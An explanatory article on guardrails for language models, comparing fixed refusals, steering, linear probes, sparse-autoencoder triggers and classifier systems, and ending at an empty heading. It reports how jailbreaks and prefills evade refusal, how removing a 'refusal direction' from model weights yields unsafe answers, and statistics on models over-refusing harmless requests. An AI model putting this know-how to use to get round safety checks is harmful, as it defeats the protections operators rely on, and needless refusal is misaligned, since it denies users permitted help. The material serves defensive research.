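# Forced refusals and a language model's own response: what an override can and cannot guarantee

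## What happens when a guarded model refuses

A guardrail is software that monitors a language model in use and intervenes when it detects a request or an answer that the operator forbids. Operators add guardrails because training alone does not make a model decline reliably. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for putting a separate monitor on Google's models. The operator chooses what happens after a detection. In the bluntest design, the guardrail replaces whatever the model was about to write with a prewritten refusal. An operator can also leave the reply to the model, push the model toward refusing but let it write the reply, or pass the request to a different model. Users often cannot tell these designs apart, but what an operator can promise differs a good deal between them.

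### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. The full reply doesn't exist until the last round, so "what the model was about to say" means what the remaining rounds would produce if nothing intervened, which is called the native continuation. It may comply, decline or answer in part, and it can differ between runs if the software draws tokens at random.

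Hugging Face, which maintains much of the standard software for open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, even in a conversation. The software joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn starts and stops. Most formats end the sequence with an assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Without that header, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

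The first words of the reply, directly after the header, largely determine whether the rest complies or refuses. The position where this is determined is called the decision point. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards and extracts harmful information. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's turn, such as the opening of a data record, which the model then continues.

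### Reading the model's internal state

A language model passes its input tokens through dozens of layers of computation to produce logits. At each layer, it computes a list of typically thousands of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, encode a great deal about the text so far, including, to a useful degree, whether it concerns something dangerous.

A linear probe extracts that one fact. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products up, adds a constant, and compares the result with a threshold:

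fire if σ(w·x + b) > τ

In this rule, x is the activation, w the list of weights, b the constant and τ the threshold, while σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a toy activation is (1, 0.4, 0.2), the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and b is zero, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7. σ turns this into about 0.85, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 fires. Developers find the weights by fitting them to examples labelled harmful or harmless. A probe therefore measures resemblance to its training examples, which is not quite the same as harm. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did badly on very long ones.

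Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study networks. They found that a single weighted sum separated categories more easily in deeper layers. Probes are appealing as guardrails mostly because they need little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the defences Anthropic built for its Claude models, estimates that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as a monitor takes about 8 billion.

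Designs differ in when they read the score. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the weighted sum over all the tokens of a prompt and makes a single decision. Cunningham and colleagues score every token as the reply appears, so the system can stop the reply before it is finished. They smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens because a single outlier could otherwise cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

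### The trigger and what follows it

A probe of this kind is one sort of trigger, a test whose positive result sets off an intervention. A trigger can run on the prompt, on generated text or on activations, and it can combine several tests. In the Anthropic system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system flags an exchange based only on their combined score. During a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of it and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on were flagged.

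The trigger does not determine the intervention. Kramár and colleagues write only that a score above the threshold lets the operator run some mitigation in place of ordinary generation. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" with no intervention at all. The guardrail records that it would have acted and lets the text through, so customers can look for mistakes before they turn on blocking.

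An operator who does want to act can either override the model's response or steer it. An override replaces the model's next words with something chosen outside the model. If the replacement is a prewritten refusal returned word for word, it is called a fixed refusal, or refusal template. The simplest override, detect-then-refuse, connects one detector to one fixed refusal. Steering lets the model write the response but changes its activations or next-token probabilities to favour refusal. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) attaches either response to the same trigger, forcing a fixed refusal regardless of what the model would have written or adjusting the logits toward safer tokens.

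### Three things that go by the name of refusal

A user whose request is refused may be seeing a native refusal, which the model generated token by token like any other reply, or text that a filter substituted. Under Amazon's "block" setting, the guardrail replaces the offending content with a preset message. AWS requires the customer to supply two of these messages in advance, one for blocked prompts and one for blocked responses, each between 1 and 500 characters long.

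The remaining possibility is that the model's provider sent only a signal, with no refusal text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request before the model has produced anything, the developer receives an empty reply and a field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If the classifier fires midway, some text may already have arrived, and Anthropic tells developers to discard it. Both cases count as successful responses, so a developer who watches only for errors will miss them, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns, although requests that fail certain input or copyright checks do return errors. What the user sees depends on the application. Anthropic advises developers to write their own friendly message, and if they do, the user sees a fixed refusal after all.

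The wording of a reply is a poor guide to which of these has happened. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put harmless questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, and nearly all of its full refusals were the same stock sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The sentence reads like a template, but the researchers treated it as the model's own reply. Software that looks for typical refusal openings can also mistake an answer for a refusal. It classed an answer on how to dispose of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster. Across all the harmless questions, this method gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2%, while human readers found 6.4% full refusals and 2% partial ones.

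### Two requests through one system

Suppose two people use a chat model that has a probe on its activations. One asks for help with bombing a school. The other, a student who wants to pass an exam, asks, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses this question to show how a guardrail can go wrong. The probe fires on both requests, which is a mistake in the student's case.

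Under native continuation, the firing has no effect, so the reply depends entirely on the model. A well-trained one declines to help with the attack and gives the student some advice on revision. Models have varied greatly in how well they handle such requests. Among those that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully complied with none of 200 plainly unsafe prompts, while Mistral's 7B model, without a safety instruction, fully complied with 64% of them. The Mistral model did better on harmless prompts that contained alarming words. It fully refused under 1% of them, while Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) fully refused 38%. These models are long out of date, but the differences between them show how much an operator has to trust the model when leaving the reply to it.

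A fixed refusal shows both people the same sentence and discards whatever the model would have written. The would-be bomber gets no help, even from a model that would have given it. The student also gets no help, though the model might have given good advice, and can't tell from the refusal that one word triggered it. If the model would have refused anyway, its own refusal might have explained more.

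The effect of steering depends on how likely the model already was to refuse. As an invented example, suppose steering adds 3 to the logit of a token that opens a refusal, which multiplies the odds of that token by e³, or about 20. A 60% chance of opening with that token on the bombing request becomes about 97%, and a 1% chance on the exam question becomes about 17%. Real methods act on more than one token. In this example, the student probably still gets an answer and the bomber probably does not. Neither outcome is guaranteed, and because the model continues to write, it can also produce a mixture, such as a refusal followed by the answer, or a warning about explosives followed by a revision timetable.

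If the probe stays silent, the choice of intervention makes no difference at all. Both people get the native continuation.

### Counting the mistakes

The exam question is the kind of prompt XSTest was built to cover. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions, 25 in each of ten types, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, as in killing a computer process. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, set the violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or concern historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made 200 unsafe questions by slightly editing the harmless ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, which covers any mixture of the two. They concluded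 that models had probably learned to react to single words during safety training. A bad score shows a real weakness, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has none, because the prompts are short English questions without any preceding conversation.

Röttger and colleagues designed the set for chat models, but it works for triggers too. Islam and colleagues ran their own guardrail model on it and reported error rates that correspond to these counts:

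| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful prompts | 191 | 9 |
| 250 harmless prompts | 10 | 240 |

The miss rate is the share of forbidden cases on which the trigger does not fire, here 9 out of 200, or 4.5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires, here 10 out of 250, or 4.0%. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted mix of both rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

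That weighting makes sense because harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a trigger with the error rates above would, over a million requests, catch 955 harmful ones and stop 39,960 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer trick questions than XSTest does, so the actual number of false alarms should be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate at Anthropic in a shadow deployment, where the system ran on live traffic without affecting the replies. Even if every flagged exchange had been harmless, false alarms would have made up only 5 in 10,000 exchanges.

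Over-refusal is broader than the trigger's false positive rate because it includes every refusal of a harmless request, whether the trigger or the model itself causes it. If a model fully refuses 6.4% of a set of harmless prompts, and a trigger that forces a fixed refusal fires on 4.0% of the same set, the total refusal rate is between 6.4% and 10.4%, depending on how much the two groups of refused prompts overlap.

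Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer, according to a stated judge. It usually differs from the miss rate, because an attack that gets past the trigger still fails if the model declines or produces nothing useful. The rate depends on the judge as well as the defence. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a marking scheme for each dangerous question and counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's reply. Their best probe, used alone, let through about 1.4% of a stored collection of some 7,000 jailbreak exchanges. They counted the defence as successful if the classifier fired at any point during the reply, which they concede may understate the rate.

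These rates count trigger firings and harmful answers, but they don't show what text reaches the user after a correct detection. An operator who relies on an override needs to know what it guarantees about that text and what it leaves uncertain.

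## How a fixed refusal is triggered and imposed

LLMSymGuard, a guardrail by Aswal and Hudelot, can either force a refusal or adjust the logits. It is a good worked example because the path from the model's activations to the refusal is short. They built it on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta chat model with about a billion parameters, and have since renamed it ConceptGuard. They call it a proof of concept, and the results support that description, since the method can easily force a refusal but struggles to decide when to do so.

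### From activations to a forced refusal

The trigger doesn't read the activations directly. It first passes them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A single number in the original activation usually helps to encode many unrelated things, so it means little to a human reader. The numbers in the longer list, called features, are supposed to be easier to interpret. One might respond to weapons, for example, and another to forged documents. LLMSymGuard's SAE turns 2,048 numbers into 8,192 features:

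f = JumpReLU(W·x + b)

Here x is the activation, W and b are values that the SAE learns, and JumpReLU sets every result below a cut-off to zero. The SAE learns by trying to rebuild the activation from the features. In its basic form, training minimises this quantity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation x̂. The second penalises large features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Nothing in the loss refers to harm, so the researchers have to look afterwards for features connected with dangerous requests.

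Most of the features turned out to be nearly inactive, and Aswal and Hudelot set those aside. For each of the others, they collected a set of 100 top tokens and used a language model to judge whether the tokens had a recognisable theme. That left 134 features. Each one has its own threshold:

τ_i = μ_i + γσ_i

In this formula, μ_i is the feature's mean activation, σ_i is its standard deviation, and γ is a number the researchers tuned. The best values of γ lay between 2.5 and 3.5. A feature above its threshold is in a high state, written h_i = 1, and otherwise h_i = 0. A logical rule then turns these ones and zeros into a decision about the prompt X. Three of the five rules have the same form:

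G(X) = BLOCK if Σ h_i ≥ K

Simple-OR sets K to 1, so a single high feature is enough. All-AND sets K to 134, so every feature has to be high. At-least-K uses a value in between. Total-Fire-Threshold counts firings rather than distinct features, with a cut-off of 10. Token-Vote counts votes from individual tokens, with a cut-off of 8.

Imposing the refusal takes one more step:

output = r if G(X) = BLOCK, and otherwise output ~ p(· | X)

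Here r is the prewritten refusal, and p(· | X) is the model's ordinary probability distribution over replies. Aswal and Hudelot force r "regardless of the model native continuation", so the model's probabilities aren't used once the rule returns BLOCK. The software also has to end the turn after the last token of r; otherwise the model may keep writing, as it would after a prefill.

### What the five rules catch

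Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts. They compared the rules with the model's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts blocked, or 1 minus the miss rate.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All-AND | 0 | 0 |
| Simple-OR | 0.928 | 0.912 |
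| At-least-K | 0.828 | 0.412 |
| Total-Fire-Threshold | 0.700 | 0.236 |
| Token-Vote | 0.788 | 0.216 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.392 | 0 |
| The model's own refusals | 0.216 | 0.016 |

Simple-OR blocks nearly every prompt, harmful or not, as one would expect from combining 134 detectors this way. If each feature fired on only 2% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, at least one would fire on 1 − 0.98¹³⁴, or about 93%, of them. Real features aren't independent, but the calculation shows how detectors that each fire rarely can combine into one that fires on almost every prompt. Rules that require more evidence do better. Token-Vote has the widest gap between its blocking rates for harmful and safe prompts, blocking 197 of the harmful ones and 54 of the safe ones.

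Aswal and Hudelot describe the false positive rates of their better rules as competitively low. That is generous to a trigger that blocks more than a fifth of safe prompts. They also report F1, a common score that combines precision (the share of blocked prompts that are harmful) with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

Token-Vote scores 0.786. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, blocking every prompt scores 0.667, so only scores above that are useful. Simple-OR scores about 0.65, which is worse than blocking everything.

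The two comparison systems are easy to beat. Islam and colleagues list F1 scores of 0.496 and 0.472 for Llama Guard 3 1B on two other collections of prompts, against 0.773 and 0.768 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Aswal and Hudelot say that they kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded, yet the model refused 54 of the 250 harmful test prompts (21.6%). If all 250 had succeeded against this model under the same conditions, its refusal rate should be close to zero. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it counts evasive and irrelevant answers as refusals, and randomness in generation could also turn an earlier success into a refusal. Choosing prompts that had succeeded against the model puts its own refusals at a disadvantage against any outside trigger, so the 21.6% doesn't estimate how often the model declines harmful requests in general.

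All these figures measure the decision to block. Aswal and Hudelot never compare the two possible responses after a block, the fixed refusal and the adjusted logits, so their experiment can't show which protects users better or annoys them less. The table also gives each rule's best configuration, so the figures are optimistic if the researchers chose the settings on the same 500 prompts.

### The same rates on ordinary traffic

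Suppose, as before, that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that an operator puts Token-Vote in front of 100,000 prompts. It would catch about 79 of the 100 harmful prompts. It would also block about 21,600 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If a fixed refusal follows every BLOCK, roughly 275 people are refused for each harmful request among them. The general formula for precision, with π as the share of prompts that are harmful, is:

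precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is small, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. Token-Vote would refuse no more harmless prompts than harmful ones only if its false positive rate fell to about 0.08%, or roughly one harmless prompt in 1,270.

A test with 250 safe prompts can't establish a rate that low. The 21.6% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Llama Guard blocked none of the 250, but a classifier that wrongly blocks 1.2% of safe prompts would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. That classifier would block about 1,200 harmless prompts in the example. Rates on real traffic may also be higher or lower than rates on test prompts, depending on how closely the safe test prompts resemble what people normally ask.

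### Whether features are the right thing to read

Part of LLMSymGuard's weakness probably comes from attaching its SAE to the model's first layer. Alain and Bengio's work on probes suggests that categories become easier to separate deeper in a network. A word such as "bomb" is already recognisable at the first layer, but the model has done little of the computation needed to distinguish a school exam from an attack. Aswal and Hudelot name the use of a single layer as a limitation of their study and plan to look at others.

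The features were also less distinct than the method requires. Of the 134, 131 responded strongly to prompts in the same category, "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", which contains most of the labels in the data. An operator would have trouble using these features to block one type of request and allow another.

SAEs may be poor detectors more generally. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compares classifiers that use SAE features with linear probes that use the raw activations. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the probe reached 0.949 and the SAE features 0.712. The features also did worse on every other model tested, and neither wider SAEs nor nonlinear classifiers closed the gap.

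The explanation offered there is that the SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction, so an SAE keeps the directions in which activations vary a lot and can drop those in which they vary little. Some of the safety signal lies in these low-variance directions. The proposed remedy is to use the raw activations for detection and the SAE features only to explain a detection afterwards.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) also monitors SAE features, and it reports better results than guardrails trained specifically to detect harm. Both this finding and the negative result could be right, because the negative result concerns a different comparison, with probes on the same model's activations. An SAE might discard part of the signal and still leave enough for a good detector, especially if its features are better than LLMSymGuard's.

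A guardrail can also work with recognisable concepts without using an SAE. *JBShield* detects jailbreaks using concepts in the network's activations, on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as subspaces. It reports an average detection accuracy of 0.95 and a fall in the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. That is much better than Token-Vote, although accuracy combines missed jailbreaks with false alarms on harmless prompts. If 5% of harmless prompts set off the trigger, about 5,000 people would be refused in the example of 100,000 prompts.

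### Before, during or after generation

LLMSymGuard decides whether to trigger a refusal before the model writes anything. Triggering at this point uses the least compute, because no reply is generated and then discarded, and the user gets the refusal at once. But the trigger has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would be harmful. A question about a toxic chemical could lead to safety advice or to production instructions, and the trigger treats both cases the same way, even if the model would reliably have given the safety advice.

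A trigger that runs after generation has the finished reply to go on. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues of the security company Enkrypt AI define a guardrail in this form in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025):

G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and otherwise nothing

Here y is the model's reply, S(y) is a risk score, and τ is the threshold. Waiting for the full reply gives the trigger the most evidence, but the application can't show any of the reply until the check is finished. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes six seconds to write, during which the user would see an empty screen. Chat applications normally display words as the model produces them, so users would notice the delay.

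Checking during generation avoids the wait, but some text may already be on the user's screen when the software stops the model. The trigger also has to work from unfinished text, and a reply that begins by naming the ingredients of an explosive might go on to warn against mixing them.

Such a trigger is also awkward to train, because most safety data labels a reply as a whole and doesn't mark the token at which it became harmful. *NExT-Guard* tries to avoid the need for token-level labels. It argues that a safeguard trained on complete replies already has information about individual tokens in its internal activations. Monitoring SAE features from a publicly available model extracts that information.

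Operators can place triggers at several positions at once. Amazon, for example, requires separate refusal messages for blocked prompts and blocked responses. Each added trigger gives the system another chance to catch a harmful exchange, but also to refuse a harmless one.

### Blocking or editing

When a reply sets off a trigger, the operator could remove only the offending part. AWS's guardrail can do this for personal data, replacing a name or telephone number with a label and delivering the rest. This works because a paragraph can still be useful without the telephone number. Instructions for building a weapon have no part that can be removed this way, and a reader might be able to guess a deleted step.

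Kuamr and colleagues give a formula for what either choice costs:

utility loss = E[U(y) − U(y′)]

U is a score for how useful a text is for the task, y is the original reply, y′ is what the user receives, and E is the average over replies. A block replaces y with a fixed refusal, so the user loses all of the reply's usefulness. An edit may lose much less, but the operator has to rely on the trigger to find every harmful passage, because the user still receives the rest of the model's text.

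An operator who edits a reply has to find the unsafe passage, which is harder than detecting that the reply contains one. A fixed refusal requires only detection. LR-Guard, a guardrail model built by Islam and colleagues, labels each prompt and also picks out the phrases that make it unsafe. On WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, its F1 score was 88.87 out of 100 for the labels and 78.23 for the phrases. These phrases came from prompts rather than replies, but the ten-point difference is still a reason for caution about editing.

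### Two generations of classifiers at Anthropic

Developers have built far better triggers than Token-Vote in several ways. Anthropic trained separate language models as triggers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The constitution is a list of written rules defining which kinds of content are allowed and which are forbidden. Anthropic had a language model generate many example conversations from these rules, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as they appeared. If the rules changed, the developers could generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

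In automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would add about 380 refusals in the example of 100,000 prompts. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that extracts detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. Participants in a public challenge in February 2025 got past a later version.

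The 2026 system that Cunningham and colleagues describe fixed a weakness in that design. The earlier reply classifier judged each reply without the rest of the conversation, so it could pass a reply that looked harmless by itself but was harmful in context. The newer classifier evaluates the whole exchange. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so Anthropic put a probe that needs little compute in front of it.

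When the probe fires on a harmless exchange, the larger classifier just examines it more closely, and the user notices nothing. The probe can therefore fire far more often than would be acceptable for a trigger that leads straight to a refusal. Token-Vote would still make a poor first stage. It would pass about 21,700 of 100,000 prompts on for closer inspection, which might be tolerable, but the 21% of harmful prompts that it misses would never reach the second classifier, so improving that classifier could not recover them.

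According to Cunningham and colleagues, the two-stage system needs about one-fortieth of the computation required to run the full exchange classifier on everything. It flags 0.05% of live traffic, which corresponds to 50 exchanges in the example. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody obtained answers to all eight test questions at the level of detail that an unprotected model would give. This is a weaker result than stopping every attack, since an attacker could succeed on some of the questions. The result also concerns a narrow subject, because Anthropic aims these classifiers at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary conversations come near. A trigger that also covered fraud, self-harm and hate speech would meet many more borderline cases, making a 0.05% flag rate much harder to achieve.

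### Probes for long prompts at Google

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on another narrow subject, help with cyberattacks, and their main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose a probe averages its scores over a prompt and fires when the average is above zero. If ten suspicious tokens in a 50-token prompt score 4 each and the other forty score −0.5, the average is 0.4 and the probe fires. If the same ten tokens appear in a 5,000-token document and the rest still score −0.5, the average falls to about −0.49 and the probe does not fire.

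The researchers responded with a family of probes that rely on the highest scores in a prompt. One of them, MultiMax, worked much better on long prompts than the older designs. In the toy example, the maximum is 4 at either length. But a long harmless document offers thousands of chances for one token to score high by accident, so the probe has to be accurate on individual tokens to keep false positives down.

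Kramár and colleagues had to both change the probes' design and train them on varied data before they worked across long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and deliberate attacks. They got the best accuracy for little compute by pairing the probe with a language model instructed to judge misuse, much as Anthropic pairs its probe with a larger classifier. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

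### LR-Guard and the price of reasoning

LR-Guard covers a wider range of harms than the Anthropic and Google systems and is designed to handle ambiguous prompts by considering two readings. An earlier guardrail from the same group, ARBITER, writes out the best case that a prompt is harmless, the best case that it is harmful, and a comparison of the two. For the question about bombing a test, the first text would discuss failing an exam and the second an explosion. Writing these texts takes time, and Islam and colleagues measured nearly ten seconds per prompt when ARBITER handled one at a time.

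LR-Guard replaces the written texts with 32 special tokens appended to the prompt: 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. The model learns their starting values in training and processes them all in one pass instead of generating them in turn. During training, the researchers rewarded LR-Guard when its activations at these positions resembled ARBITER's activations when ARBITER reasoned in words. The time per prompt fell to about half a second, or 0.07 seconds if the operator needed only the verdict.

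LR-Guard's speed came with little loss of accuracy, since its F1 on WildGuardMix was 88.87, compared with 89.10 for ARBITER. It missed 3.30% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 4.00% of XSTest's harmless but alarming questions. Token-Vote's false positive rate of 21.6% was measured on different prompts, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but Token-Vote seems to raise false alarms several times as often on prompts chosen to cause them.

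Its accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of prompt it was trained on. The version trained on WildGuardMix scored 69.25 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and an AI, while a version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.69. An operator whose users write differently from the training data will probably see error rates that differ from the published ones.

LR-Guard can also write out its reasoning on request, which could help an operator who has to explain a refusal. The text is generated after the decision and does not influence it. To check that the special tokens mattered, Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' activations with ones from other prompts. Activations from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, so the tokens do affect the verdict. This does not show that the written explanation gives the actual reason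 for the verdict.

### How far a stricter trigger has to cost users

Kumar and colleagues argue that any attempt to let less harm through must make answers less useful, block more harmless content, or take longer. They call this the "no free lunch" hypothesis. They tested 22 configurations of commercial services, open classifiers and general language models given moderation instructions. The table shows some of these configurations' F1 scores on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and on WildJailbreak, and their average time per check on the attack sets.

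| | PHTest | WildJailbreak | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.636 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.975 | 0.819 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.962 | 0.909 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Large, simple instructions | 0.951 | 0.782 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large, detailed instructions | 0.882 | 0.929 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large, step-by-step reasoning | 0.825 | 0.842 | 8.7 |
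| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 |

Several rows fit the hypothesis. Azure's filter made no mistakes on the harmless prompts but let most of the attacks through. More detailed instructions raised Mistral Large's score on attacks by about 0.15 and lowered its score on harmless prompts by 0.07. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail, which isn't in the table, scored 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but only 0.112 on a public collection of harmless prompts. Many prompts in that collection ask the model to play a role, as jailbreaks often do.

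The results should be read with some caution, partly because Enkrypt AI sells one of the products tested, which came out as both fast and fairly accurate. Kumar and colleagues define a guardrail as a check on the model's replies, but they instruct the language models to judge user queries, so those models' scores reflect prompt filtering more than reply checking. The models are also one or two generations out of date.

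The hypothesis is stronger than the data support. Mistral Large did better on both sets with detailed instructions than with step-by-step reasoning, and took a fifth of the time. Anthropic's second system flagged less traffic than its first had added in refusals, cost less to run, and still withstood long attacks. An operator who has one detector and can only move its threshold cannot avoid the trade-off, but a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once. When the trigger leads to a fixed refusal, the model can answer each harmless prompt that the better detector no longer flags.

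## How a model refuses without an override

When a trigger doesn't fire, or an operator hasn't installed one, only the model's own training can make it refuse a harmful request. Safety training adjusts the same weights that produce every other reply, rather than giving the model a separate list of rules, so anything that disturbs the model's computation early enough can prevent it from refusing on its own. Researchers have traced parts of the refusal process inside open models, whose activations anyone can read.

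### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, which include the assistant header. They then subtracted one average from the other:

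r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result is a list of numbers as long as the activation. It is like an arrow pointing from harmless prompts toward harmful ones. Each layer and token position has its own arrow, so the researchers compared them on further prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model's other behaviour least. They called it the refusal direction.

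To make a model refuse, they added r to its activations at one layer:

x′ = x + r

Suppose a toy activation averages (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so that r, the difference, is (2, 0). Adding r to a harmless prompt's activation at (1.2, 0.8) moves it to (3.2, 0.8), near the harmful average. Adding r to the activations of real models made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but after the part of their activations along r was removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

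Some of the same paper's data suggest that refusal is more complicated than a single switch. The researchers also removed the direction permanently from the models' weights and measured the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests. It was 79.2% for Qwen 7B, a model from Alibaba. For Llama 2 7B it was 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with Meta's default one, so that model presumably had another way to refuse.

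Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed the direction separately for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction instead affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information or deflecting the question.

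Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), also found more than one direction. They describe cones in activation space, each containing infinitely many directions that can cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues had therefore found an effective way to control refusal, but the computation that normally produces it involves more than their single direction.

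### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by comparing the models' activations on harmful prompts, which the models mostly refused, with those on harmless prompts, which they mostly answered. The direction could therefore reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. In three open chat models, they examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the reply. Harmful requests that the model answered had activations resembling those of other harmful requests at the first position, but those of answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused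 resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second. Activations at the first position therefore mostly carry information about harm, and those at the second mostly carry information about whether the model will refuse.

A second experiment tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. The model tended to switch to an affirmative answer when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but kept answering "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction. If the two directions represented the same thing, they should have changed the answer in the same way.

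The tokens between the user's message and the reply seem to matter a good deal for refusal. Zhao and colleagues measured how often each model refused a set of harmful instructions with these tokens in place and without them:

| | With the tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models may form much of the refusal signal only when they reach the assistant header, which is why one steering method re-inserts the header partway through a reply. But removing the header also disturbs the chat format, which could explain part of the drop.

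Because the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, an operator's trigger can detect harm in requests that the model would go on to answer. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. It did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, or better, across several kinds of jailbreak. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left most of the harmfulness signal intact, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The separation also helps explain over-refusal, since a model can refuse the student's question about bombing a test even when its activations at the end of the question indicate that the request is harmless.

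### Why the first few tokens matter so much

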